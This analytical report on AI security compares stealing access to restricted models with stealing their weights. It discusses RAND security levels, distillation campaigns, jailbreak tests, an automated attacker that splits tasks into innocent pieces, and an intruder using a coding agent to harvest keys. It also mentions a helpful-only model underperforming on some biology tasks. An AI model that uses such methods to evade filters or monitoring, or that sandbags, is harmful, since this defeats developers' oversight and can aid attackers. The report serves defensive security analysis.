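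One incident seems more likely than two, since two would mean that Anthropic's vendors let people access the same restricted model twice within a month. But nobody has confirmed that there was only one.

The two versions also differ in who committed access theft. In Bloomberg's version, the contractor misused access the company had given them, and the friends committed access theft by using it. In Anthropic's version, the contractors committed access theft themselves, because they had a legitimate job on the platform but no right to the key.

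### Cases with customers' keys

Thieves more often seem to want ordinary customer access. Microsoft filed a lawsuit over a group it calls Storm-2139, which stole keys from customers of its AI service and resold the access.

A stolen customer key can also hurt the customer directly. According to rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account or key against the customer's own systems, data or employees, and caught several of them only by looking at many requests over time. Such an attack needs no special model because the thief benefits from what the customer has already connected to the account.

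Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers malicious cyber operations from December 2025 to August 2026, a period that includes the Mythos Preview incident. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, and points to safeguards that greatly reduce those models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The limited access to Mythos probably helped too. The finding is consistent with the Discord group's claim that it built websites, but it covers only activity that Anthropic detected and considered malicious.

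### Gaps in the public record

| Case | Credential | What it opened | Safeguards known to be missing | Time open | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, spring 2025 | Employee's API key | At least 60 private or fine-tuned models | None | At least 59 days | None shown |
| xAI, July 2025 | DOGE employee's API key | More than four dozen models | None | Days before the press report | None shown |
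| Mythos Preview, as Bloomberg reported it | Contractor's access, with a guessed address | Mythos Preview; other unreleased models, by a member's claim | None | About 14 days before the press report | Simple websites, by the group's account |
| Mythos Preview, as Anthropic reported it | API key obtained through a flaw | Several models, including Mythos Preview | Biological classifiers | Roughly two weeks for Mythos Preview, several weeks for the route | Use outside assigned work; Anthropic judged the risk low |

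There appears to be no public case in which an attacker phished a developer's employee and used the login to access a helpful-only model. The phishing attempt that OpenAI described in 2024 failed, and the group in the Mythos Preview case already included at least one contractor. People therefore infer the possibility of this most serious form of access theft from how these systems work.

That absence is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. GitGuardian looks for exposed keys and can find them only in the places it scans, so it would not detect a login that someone phished and kept private. The Discord group went to a reporter and demonstrated what it had, which a spy or a criminal would have no reason to do.

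## Stealing access compared with stealing weights

As far as anyone has reported, nobody copied a model's weights in any of these cases, but security planners have studied weight theft more than any other loss. The US research organisation RAND published an influential plan for preventing it, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Many of its measures would also protect staff logins, but its strictest rules don't apply to someone who only asks a model questions.

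### Why RAND concentrates on weights

A model's weights are valuable because they contain the result of everything expensive about making it: the chips, the training data and the research. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights skips those costs and needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of its parts, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

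Weights are easier to protect than most of a developer's secrets. They take up terabytes, and few employees need to read them directly, so a company can restrict access to them and watch for large transfers. By contrast, an engineer can memorize the architecture, and much of the training data comes from public websites.

RAND acknowledges that misuse of legitimate APIs matters but leaves it out of its study. An outsider's use of a stolen staff login is close to that excluded case, because the outsider sends ordinary requests through an ordinary interface under an employee's name.

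The study lists 38 ways to get at weights, in nine categories. Attackers can run their own code on a company's machines, take over credentials, break the access control system, or get around it through a badly configured server or a forgotten copy of the weights. They can tap networks, enter buildings, compromise suppliers, or recruit and threaten staff. The ninth category covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. Most of these methods would also work for someone who wanted to use a model rather than copy it.

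RAND notes that a stolen login can be the whole attack or a step towards a larger one. In its example, an attacker uses an employee's account to reset the counters that limit how much a customer can ask the model. The attacker could then use the customer account to collect enough answers to train an imitation. RAND therefore did consider an attacker who wants answers, but as a means of copying the model.

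### The five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five groups by their resources and defines a security level (SL) for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure for weights | Example of a measure that also hinders access theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A log of who accessed the weights | A second proof of identity at login |
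| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights stored on servers, never on laptops | Mock phishing attacks on staff |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff work with weights without reading them | Blocking of suspicious queries and caps on use per credential |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data | A separate program that blocks outputs that look malicious |
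| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network | Software only from in-house teams or extremely reliable suppliers |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for any developer and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary written after the Mythos Preview incident, gives an outside estimate that frontier developers are at roughly SL3. A company can be at SL3 for its weights but well below that for the accounts that use them.

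The tightest rules cover what RAND calls sensitive interactions, which include reading the weights and changing the code or settings that protect them. From SL2 upwards, staff must use a hardware key for each such action, or again after a short pause of perhaps a minute. At SL3, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and security staff review sensitive actions before they go ahead. RAND treats inference, or having the model produce answers, separately from access to the weights. An engineer at an SL3 company might therefore need a colleague's approval to edit code near the weights but not to question an unreleased model.

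SL3 includes some protection against someone impersonating that engineer. The company should watch for jailbreaks, dangerous questions and unusual volumes of use, combine each user's behaviour across sessions, and suspend accounts in severe cases. For sufficiently capable models, it also shouldn't run a separate API that escapes the usual limits and monitoring. RAND intended this to protect weights, but applying the same rule to misuse filters would have prevented Anthropic from letting contractors' conversations run without biological classifiers.

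The levels also affect how many people are worth targeting. RAND suggests that at SL3 no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Some of its experts wanted access to the weights limited to the low tens of people, while others thought so small a group unnecessary or unworkable. Nobody proposes a similar limit on how many employees can query a model. Mythos Preview went into widespread internal use within weeks, so an attacker probably had many more people to target for a login that could query it than for one that could copy its weights.

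*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for the top level, covering data centres that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* (Institute for Security and Technology) describes a project with over 50 participants that covers physical, insider and supply-chain security as well as hacking. Stronger insider and supply-chain security would help against access theft, because the thief looks like an insider and may get in through a supplier. Hardening the data centre helps less if its servers accept the thief's login.

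### How much data each theft moves

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, would take up 1.05 terabytes if each were stored in one byte. At an illustrative speed of 1 megabyte a second, an attacker would need about 12 days to send out the file.

A model's answers take up far less space than its weights. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each takes about 4 bytes to store. Ten million tokens come to around 7.5 million words, or 75 long novels, and fit into 40 megabytes. Transferring them at the same speed takes 40 seconds.

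| What leaves the company | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a second | Time at 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1.05 terabytes | 12 days | About 300 years |
| The weights compressed to half a byte each | 525 gigabytes | 6 days | About 150 years |
| Ten million tokens of answers | 40 megabytes | 40 seconds | 100 hours |
| One answer of 2,000 tokens | 8 kilobytes | Less than a hundredth of a second | 72 seconds |

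The last column uses a limit that RAND suggests for servers where researchers can run any code on the weights. At that speed, copying the example model would take longer than a lifetime, but a thief could still take the ten million tokens in just over four days. A single answer, which may be all the thief needs, would take about a minute.

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them egress bandwidth controls. They restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and Anthropic explained in its announcement that this makes the size of the weights a security advantage. The controls were preliminary at the time, and Anthropic hasn't published the speeds. The company hoped eventually to set them so low that even an attacker who had already broken into much of its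 network would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed.

Answers are much smaller than the weights, so a limit on server output is less effective against their theft. The developer can't simply tighten the limit until it blocks them, because the servers exist to send answers. RAND suggests that the total yearly output of a server used by researchers might stay below 1% of the size of the weights. For the example model, 1% is 10.5 gigabytes, enough for 2.6 billion tokens.

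A cap on how fast each account can use the model is more effective. At 100 tokens a second, RAND's example, ten million tokens would take nearly 28 hours to produce, however fast the connection. But a thief could still collect more than 8 million tokens a day from one login, and a much lower cap would slow down employees who run coding agents all day.

Limits on outgoing data don't fully prevent weight theft either. A compressed copy often works well, and in models that use only some of their parts for each answer, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file. A tenth of the example model is 105 gigabytes, which would take about 29 hours to send at 1 megabyte a second, compared with 12 days for the full file.

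Under RAND's example limits, up to 50 approved researchers could each take out 1 gigabyte a month. Attackers who controlled all 50 accounts could remove 600 gigabytes in a year, more than half of the example model and far above the 1% guideline. Ten million tokens of answers would use 4% of one researcher's monthly allowance. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought these limits extremely useful, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate research.

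### What each thief has afterwards

| | Access theft | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief must obtain | A login, session or key with permission to use the model | The weights, or control of code that can read them, and a way to move a very large file |
| Hardware needed afterwards | A laptop | Enough specialised chips to hold and run the model |
| How long it lasts | Until the credential expires or someone cancels it | Indefinitely |
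| Whether the developer can reverse it | It can stop new requests but can't take back old answers | No |
| What the developer can see | Every request, if it keeps and reads the logs | Nothing, once the thief runs the copy privately |
| Freedom to retrain | Only with tools the account can reach | Complete |
| Scale of use | Limited by the account and the risk of detection | Limited by the thief's hardware, and the thief can pass on copies |

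Stealing weights usually takes more steps than stealing access. Anthropic divides an attack on its weights into getting in, gaining wider permissions, and finding and extracting the data. An attacker who compromises an employee with the right permissions can steal access after the first step. If the employee has only ordinary permissions, the attacker must also gain wider ones before reaching a restricted model, but never has to extract a large file.

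Anthropic has also added requirements specifically for access to weights. An employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. An attacker with one compromised account is therefore less likely to get the weights, but may still be able to query a model that the account's owner uses every day.

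Someone who steals the weights needs hardware to run them, which is a real obstacle for an individual but a small one for a government or a large company. Loading the example model takes 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the model needs more memory while it runs. Running costs are lower than the model's size might suggest. RAND's 2024 estimate was less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $50 for ten million. Someone with a stolen login uses the developer's chips at the developer's expense.

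The length of access matters most for slow projects. The experts Anthropic consulted thought that models could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons mainly by helping with long processes that require repeated questions. A person who loses access after an afternoon may not get far with such a project, although Anthropic is unsure how long an attacker would need access. Someone with a stolen copy of the model could keep using it throughout the project, including to ask follow-up questions after failed experiments.

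Someone who steals the weights can also train the model further. Anthropic thinks a model's safeguards are probably easy to remove this way. An attacker who only wants to avoid refusals can get much the same result without any training by logging in to a helpful-only version. But an attacker with the weights can also train the model on private data, specialise it in attacking a particular kind of system, or build on it for years.

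### The argument for setting outsiders aside

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, leave out most outside attackers because, they say in footnote 21, stealing an internal model "is likely no easier (and possibly harder)" than stealing the weights of a public one. If so, outsiders are a general security problem for the company, and a report on internal use needn't cover them separately.

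It is plausible, but not certain, that an internal model's weights are harder to steal than a public model's. A developer has to put a public model on enough servers to handle its customers, sometimes in other companies' data centres, while an internal model can stay on fewer machines. But researchers are still working on the internal model, and RAND points out that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally gives its users full access to the weights. A model still being researched may therefore be easier to copy than a finished one that customers can reach only through a narrow interface.

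Anyone can buy access to a public model, but how easily an outsider can get access to an internal one depends on the least secure account that can use it. That account could be poorly protected even if the model's weights are very secure.

The footnote excludes hackers who want "direct unauthorized access to internal models", which would include people with stolen logins, but the reason it gives concerns only theft of the model itself. Delaney and colleagues do include outsiders who work with an insider. An employee who types a password into a fake login page isn't working with the attacker, but the attacker gets the same account as if they were.

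The gap matters more if, as they expect, companies become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research. That would leave internal models further ahead of public ones and make them more attractive to steal. Someone with a stolen login could use those internal models without removing any weights.

The guide would still cover part of the problem, because companies following it would report on monitoring, on how many people have each tier of access and on defences against social engineering (manipulating staff into giving attackers what they want). RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as them. But background checks and warnings about prosecution, which may deter a dishonest employee, do nothing to stop a stranger from using an honest employee's session.

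### Training a copy on stolen answers

Access theft can lead to something close to weight theft through distillation, which means training another model on the original model's answers. The new model has its own weights, and the original's developer can't revoke access to them. Distillation is also a normal, legitimate technique that AI companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

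Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 13 million by MiniMax. Together they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a single account might have looked like it belonged to a busy customer.

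Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the companies went through proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

The requests concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which is good material for training a model to reason. It also had Claude grade answers so that another model could learn from the grades. Most of these requests would look harmless individually. Anthropic says it recognized the activity by the volume of similar requests from accounts that acted in coordination and sometimes shared payment methods.

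Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence and traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Outsiders can't check its records. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the case to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so it has reasons to stress the scale. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three had yet responded publicly.

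These campaigns used customer accounts opened under false pretences, and nobody has suggested that they involved staff logins, but they give a sense of volume. Anthropic doesn't say how long the answers were. If they averaged 1,000 tokens, all 16 million would take up 64 gigabytes, about 6% of the size of the example model's weights, and could be copied out in 18 hours at 1 megabyte a second. Anthropic's threshold for a successful attack is roughly 10,000 transcripts. At 1,000 tokens each, that is ten million tokens, which would take 40 seconds at the same speed.

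A staff login would give a distiller access to a model that isn't on sale yet, which 24,000 customer accounts can't. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Such a company would presumably value a model that its competitors couldn't buy for another six weeks. But all the requests would come from one employee's account, or a few. Thousands of conversations under one name might stand out, unless that employee normally ran automated tests or agents that produced as many.

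Distillation gives the thief something less valuable than the original weights. The thief needs a reasonably good model to start from, chips and people who know how to train it. The resulting model learns only what the original's answers show, so it may match the original in coding but remain well behind it elsewhere. In a more direct method, called model extraction, an attacker calculates the weights from the model's answers. RAND cites researchers who recovered one component of several OpenAI models this way, using ordinary API access. Its experts' views on full extraction ranged from very easy to obviously impossible.

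### From a model session to code or weights

A thief who steals a session with an agent may be able to do whatever the agent can do, as well as get the text a chatbot would provide. Internal models often have access to private code, training systems, security controls and model weights, according to Delaney and colleagues. They expect this access to increase, because a model needs to read code and run experiments on computers to automate AI research.

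An intruder might first ask a coding agent to explain how the company's internal services authenticate to each other. The request looks routine, and the agent searches the code with its own permissions. If it finds a key that someone left in a file, the intruder can use the key, or have the agent use it, to open another system, which may hold more keys. RAND calls this expanding illegitimate access and cites the US retailer Target, where attackers first broke into a heating and air-conditioning supplier and used its connection to reach the retailer's customer data.

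The agent makes the search quicker, since the intruder doesn't have to learn their way around an unfamiliar company. It can also give the intruder access to more if its permissions are broader than those of the employee whose session they stole. If it is a helpful-only model, it might not refuse any of these requests.

Stealing the weights is harder than stealing access. At Anthropic, a second person has to approve access to the weights, and an agent can't press a physical key. The intruder would also have to get the file past the limits on outgoing data. An intruder might avoid those limits by leaving the weights where they are. If the stolen account lets an agent start training runs, the intruder could have it train an altered version of the model on the company's own chips and then use that version through the same login, although someone might notice the computing time used for training.

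Code and ideas are easier to take than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design knowledge that make models better, some of which can be passed on in a short conversation or read off a screen. It lists 44 ways to steal them and proposes five security levels to match those for weights. RAND considers these insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. An agent that can read a company's research notes could summarise a valuable technique in a page of a few kilobytes, which is too small to trigger limits designed for terabytes.

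Attackers have apparently stolen this kind of knowledge without accessing a model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a report that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and learned private details of its technology. There appears to be no public case of an intruder using a developer's own agent to reach the developer's code or weights.

Stealing access can also lead to stealing weights through blackmail. RAND describes recruiters who persuade an employee to do something slightly wrong, then threaten to report it unless the employee does more. The recruiters don't have to reveal who they work for, and they can adapt their story to the employee's beliefs. An employee might think it a small favour to let a friendly stranger try an unreleased model. If that employee also had access to the weights, the recruiter could use the threat of exposure to demand help stealing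 them.

### Why losing the weights is worse

A developer can cancel a stolen login but can't recall leaked weights, because anyone who has downloaded the files can keep and share them. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. These cases involved models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

A thief who steals the weights also avoids every safeguard that runs on the developer's servers, including monitoring. Anthropic says it centres its security standard on weights for this reason, because a thief could run the model elsewhere and have "persistent and unfettered access". If the thief steals only access, the developer has a chance of seeing what they asked and working out what they may have learned.

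The difference is greatest for an attacker with a lot of hardware. A government with its own data centres could run thousands of copies of a stolen model at once, on hacking or on its own AI research, and nobody outside would know. If it had stolen only access, it would have to put all that work through a few staff accounts, and the volume would probably expose it. A stolen copy falls behind as the developer releases better models, whereas a stolen login may open the newest one. But a copy that was dangerous when it was stolen remains dangerous, and the thief can keep improving it.

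For a short task, stealing access can do similar damage to stealing weights. Anthropic's engineers got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight, and an intruder with a stolen login could do the same. Cancelling the login the next day would stop the intruder from requesting another exploit, but the first would still work until the software's maker fixed the flaw and users installed the update.

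## Whether missing safeguards make a breach worse

An intruder who wants a working exploit by morning needs a model that can write one and doesn't refuse. Any sufficiently new model may have the ability. Whether it complies depends on its safeguards, which developers relax for some of their own staff. A company whose internal safeguards are weaker than its public ones therefore seems to have more to lose from a stolen login. The argument goes like this:

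1. Some staff credentials open models with fewer safeguards than the public gets.
2. Those safeguards would have stopped requests that an intruder wants answered.
3. The intruder couldn't get equally good help elsewhere.
4. The missing safeguards therefore add to the harm that a breach makes possible.

The conclusion is about possible harm, not harm that has happened, and it fails whenever one of the premises is false. The comparison with help from elsewhere is about marginal uplift, the help an attacker gains from a model beyond what they could already get. A model can be very good at something dangerous and still provide almost no marginal uplift if a free model is just as good at it.

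### Whether a stolen login would open such a model

Anthropic's helpful-only versions and unfiltered contractor platforms show that some credentials open models with fewer safeguards. But helpful-only access may be limited to a few people, in which case most stolen logins wouldn't provide it. If 2 in 100 staff accounts could open a helpful-only model (an invented figure), a thief with one random login would have a 2% chance of success. But larger organisations in Verizon's data had around 20 credential leaks a year. If all 20 logins worked and belonged to random employees, the chance that at least one opened the model would be about 33%. The real chance would be lower, because many leaked logins have expired and other checks stop some of the rest. A thief could improve the odds by choosing targets carefully, for instance by looking for people whose public profiles mention testing models for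 dangerous abilities.

Restricting access therefore makes this kind of breach rarer but no less harmful when it happens. The premise holds despite the objection, because it requires only that some credentials give access to such models. The objection matters more for estimating how likely the harm is.

Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its filters, and its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers a similar theft, in which an attacker steals an exempt customer's API key. The company thought this unlikely, partly because it checks these customers' security and monitors their use. It also pays outside firms to look for black markets in keys from exempt organisations. The published report lists seven ways someone might get sustained help with a weapon, which include stealing the weights but not using a stolen employee login.

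### The same model with and without safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, so the differences between them show the effect of the extra safeguards. Anthropic screens all of Fable 5's traffic with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. If the probe finds something suspicious, a separate language model helps decide whether to block the conversation. In the chat apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Programs that use the standard API get a refusal unless their developer has set up a fallback.

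Anthropic didn't publish hacking scores for Fable 5, because the filters fired consistently on its hacking tests and the scores would have been nearly the same as Opus 4.8's. The scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 therefore show roughly how much hacking capability an invited user and an ordinary customer, respectively, can get.

| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a full working exploit for Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% |
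| Exploit-building steps completed for flaws in Chrome's code engine | 78% | 40% |
| Open-source targets where the model at least gained the ability to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The Firefox test started from crashes that an earlier Claude model had found. Mythos 5 had to turn one of them into an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere, and it succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a layer that confines the damage from a successful attack, so these exploits wouldn't by themselves have taken over a real user's computer.

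An intruder would gain a lot from using Mythos 5 to turn crashes into working exploits, but little from using it to reproduce known flaws, where the gap is much smaller.

Filters can also react late. In the Chrome test, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but only after 27 turns on average (in each turn, the model acts and sees the result). A customer might therefore get some useful work from the stronger model before the block.

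Mythos 5 and Fable 5 respond almost identically to plainly harmful questions. When Anthropic tested them with prompts in seven languages across 16 policy areas, Mythos 5 gave a harmless response to 97.09% and Fable 5 to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. The refusals come from training, which both versions share, so someone who stole access to Mythos 5 and asked for help planning a mass shooting would probably get the same refusal as a customer.

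The extra filters matter mainly for requests that both defenders and attackers make, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. Refusal training can't block all of these requests without making the model useless for security work. Even a helpful-only model doesn't always comply. Anthropic noticed the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considering refusal, or doing worse than it could, on a small share of biology tasks.

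Missing filters don't help an intruder who only builds websites, as the Discord group said it did. But they may help someone who wants to train a rival model, because Fable 5's filters also screen for distillation attempts and work on building frontier language models, and an unfiltered login would avoid those checks.

### How much work a jailbreak takes

Some people get past the safeguards on public models. If jailbreaking were quick and produced answers as good as an unrestricted model's, an intruder would have little reason to steal an account with unrestricted access, and the missing safeguards would hardly make a breach worse.

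In early 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind its filters. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past the filters on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. A method that worked on seven questions didn't automatically work on the eighth, which took at least three more hours.

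Jailbroken answers also tended to be less detailed. Anthropic gave each answer points for details that a helpful-only model often included, such as a temperature or a purification step. Averaged over the eight questions, jailbroken answers scored 4.8 and helpful-only answers 7.0. This somewhat exaggerates the loss of detail, because participants moved on once they had a passing score. On one question, the jailbroken answers did slightly better.

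A small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025 tested whether this loss of detail matters. Twenty-four people with a scientific background but no biology experience had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a protected model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak whenever the model refused.

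The helpful-only group wrote significantly better plans than the other two groups. The jailbreak group did no better than the people with internet search, even though Anthropic had given it an extra day because of technical problems. This is the most direct evidence that a model without safeguards is more useful to an attacker than a jailbroken one, since the participants were given the jailbreak and didn't have to find one themselves. But each group had only eight people, and Anthropic tested only one jailbreak. It warns that other jailbreaks may weaken the model less.

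Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic gave the final safeguards against its use for hacking to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to the model's system card, the testers had a jailbreak within a few hours that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. UK AISI was still working on the jailbreak at the time. It cautioned against using the hours spent to compare the safeguards with other models', because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

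Participants in a public bounty programme had less success. They made about 100,000 attempts on a version of Opus 4.8 with similar filters, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task, but no universal jailbreak, which would work on most requests in a field. They couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, so a real attacker would have had more options. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, did get a similarly protected model to exploit a flaw in Firefox, but it needed five days to adapt an existing method to the final safeguards.

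Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7. The attacker broke tasks into small, innocent-looking pieces and started again when a filter blocked it. It completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks against the ordinary Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, but only 5% against Fable 5. The test also suggests that an intruder with a stolen login to a helpful-only model could have that model search for jailbreaks of other models, even if it isn't the most capable one.

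A skilled person needs days of work to break the best public safeguards, and often gets poorer results. Stealing a login also takes work. Anthropic's bounty for a universal weapons jailbreak went up to $26,000 in 2025, far more than brokers typically ask for an ordinary company login, but such a login would rarely give access to a helpful-only model.

Jailbreaks also stop working once developers fix them. Anthropic expected to fix many within one to ten days by retraining its filters. It predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. Someone relying on a jailbreak can lose it partway through a project, much as an intruder can lose a stolen login.

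All these figures come from tests of one company's safeguards, and other public models can be much easier to misuse. In 2025, Anthropic noted that effective universal jailbreaks were widely known for most models without filters like its own. When a developer's public model has only weak safeguards, a version without them lets an attacker do little more than a customer already can.

### Hacking help from other models

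Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. If that model is as capable as the one a thief could reach with a stolen login, the login gives the thief no added capability. Using the login might even be worse for the thief, because the developer could notice the intrusion.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's capability index was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Because the index combines tests of many abilities, the gap in any one of them may be wider or narrower.

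UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and frontier models at four to seven months in July 2026. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well as February's Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open models had been catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. The two organisations use different tests, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened again.

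The open models' own safeguards made almost no difference to the institute's tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, refused a few tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 in computing with V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Someone who needs only the hacking help that last winter's models could give therefore has no financial reason to break into an AI company.

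For many attacks, an intruder could get equal help without stolen credentials. Criminals who write convincing phishing messages or exploit known flaws can probably manage with a model they download.

Models a few months apart can still differ greatly in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), co-produced by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a model that Moonshot AI released in July and planned to make open-weight by the end of the month. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the set of Chrome flaws that Anthropic had also used, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed. The leading US models averaged about 76%, The Decoder reports.

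The gap was wider for complete attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which is usually the goal of an exploit, while the strongest US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. TechInformed notes that the testers had switched off those models' system-level safeguards, which stay on in the public versions. The test therefore comes close to comparing an intruder's two options, an unfiltered closed model and the best open model available.

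Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, and The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards didn't block offensive work. But someone who wanted new exploits for a well-defended browser would have gained much more from a stolen employee login than from Kimi K3.

Public models from other companies are another alternative. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of UK AISI's full attack simulations. But in Anthropic's runs, GPT-5.5 completed only 34% of the steps in the Chrome test with its safeguards off. That is close to Kimi K3's 32% and less than half of Mythos 5's 78%, though different groups ran the tests. In the summer of 2026, an attacker could find several public models of roughly similar strength on this test, but none near the restricted ones.

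Staff also get new models before the public does. Epoch AI and UK AISI measure how far open models lag behind a closed model from the date of its release, so their figures leave out the time when only staff have it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. If the usual lag applied, an intruder who gained access at the start of that period would have been about five and a half to eight and a half months ahead of open models. UK AISI warns that its figures don't predict when open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made.

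UK AISI judged that Mythos 5, a restricted model, could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside them. No model the institute tested completed a simulation with some basic defences, and its simulated networks have no defenders who react to an attack. A stolen login to such a model might help an intruder break into a small firm, but the tests don't show that it would be enough against a well-defended one.

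### Help with biological weapons

The comparison is harder to make for biology. UK AISI's estimate of how far open models lag covers only hacking, and the institute warns against applying it to other abilities. Epoch AI's estimate of four months is an average over general tests. Open models could be further behind in dangerous biology, or hardly behind at all.

Answers about laboratory work are also harder to check than exploits. An attacker can run an exploit and see at once whether it works, but an error in a laboratory protocol may appear only after weeks of work, and a novice may not understand what went wrong. A model can therefore contain a lot of accurate knowledge and still not help a novice produce anything.

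A randomised trial of laboratory work by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, found no significant gain for novices who used AI models from mid-2025. Anthropic's trial with 24 novices had found a clear gain from a helpful-only model at about the same time, but it graded written plans, not laboratory work. The two results are compatible if the model improved people's plans without giving them the practical skill to carry them out. The newer trial is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but those models are now more than a year old, and a trial of this kind could have missed a small effect.

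The case for large marginal uplift now concerns more skilled people. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It thought the model could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new biological weapon and noticeably improve the team's chances of success. But it judged that the model couldn't yet replace most kinds of world-class expertise, partly because the model was weak at coming up with new ideas and recovering from serious mistakes.

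The strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, three of them experts in plant disease, were each paired with a specialist in using language models and given 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease expert beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

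All six teams used the model, so the exercise can't show how much better they did than people without it, and six teams is a very small sample. It suggests that the model made up for missing specialist knowledge, at least on paper and in a single task. In a separate trial about catastrophic scenarios, five teams used the model to plan a biological attack, and every plan still had critical gaps.

In Anthropic's chemical tests, too, the model was more useful to users with more expertise. Users had to check its arithmetic and spot overconfident claims, which required training. Missing safeguards may therefore add more to the danger from a trained team than from an untrained individual, even though the individual has more to learn.

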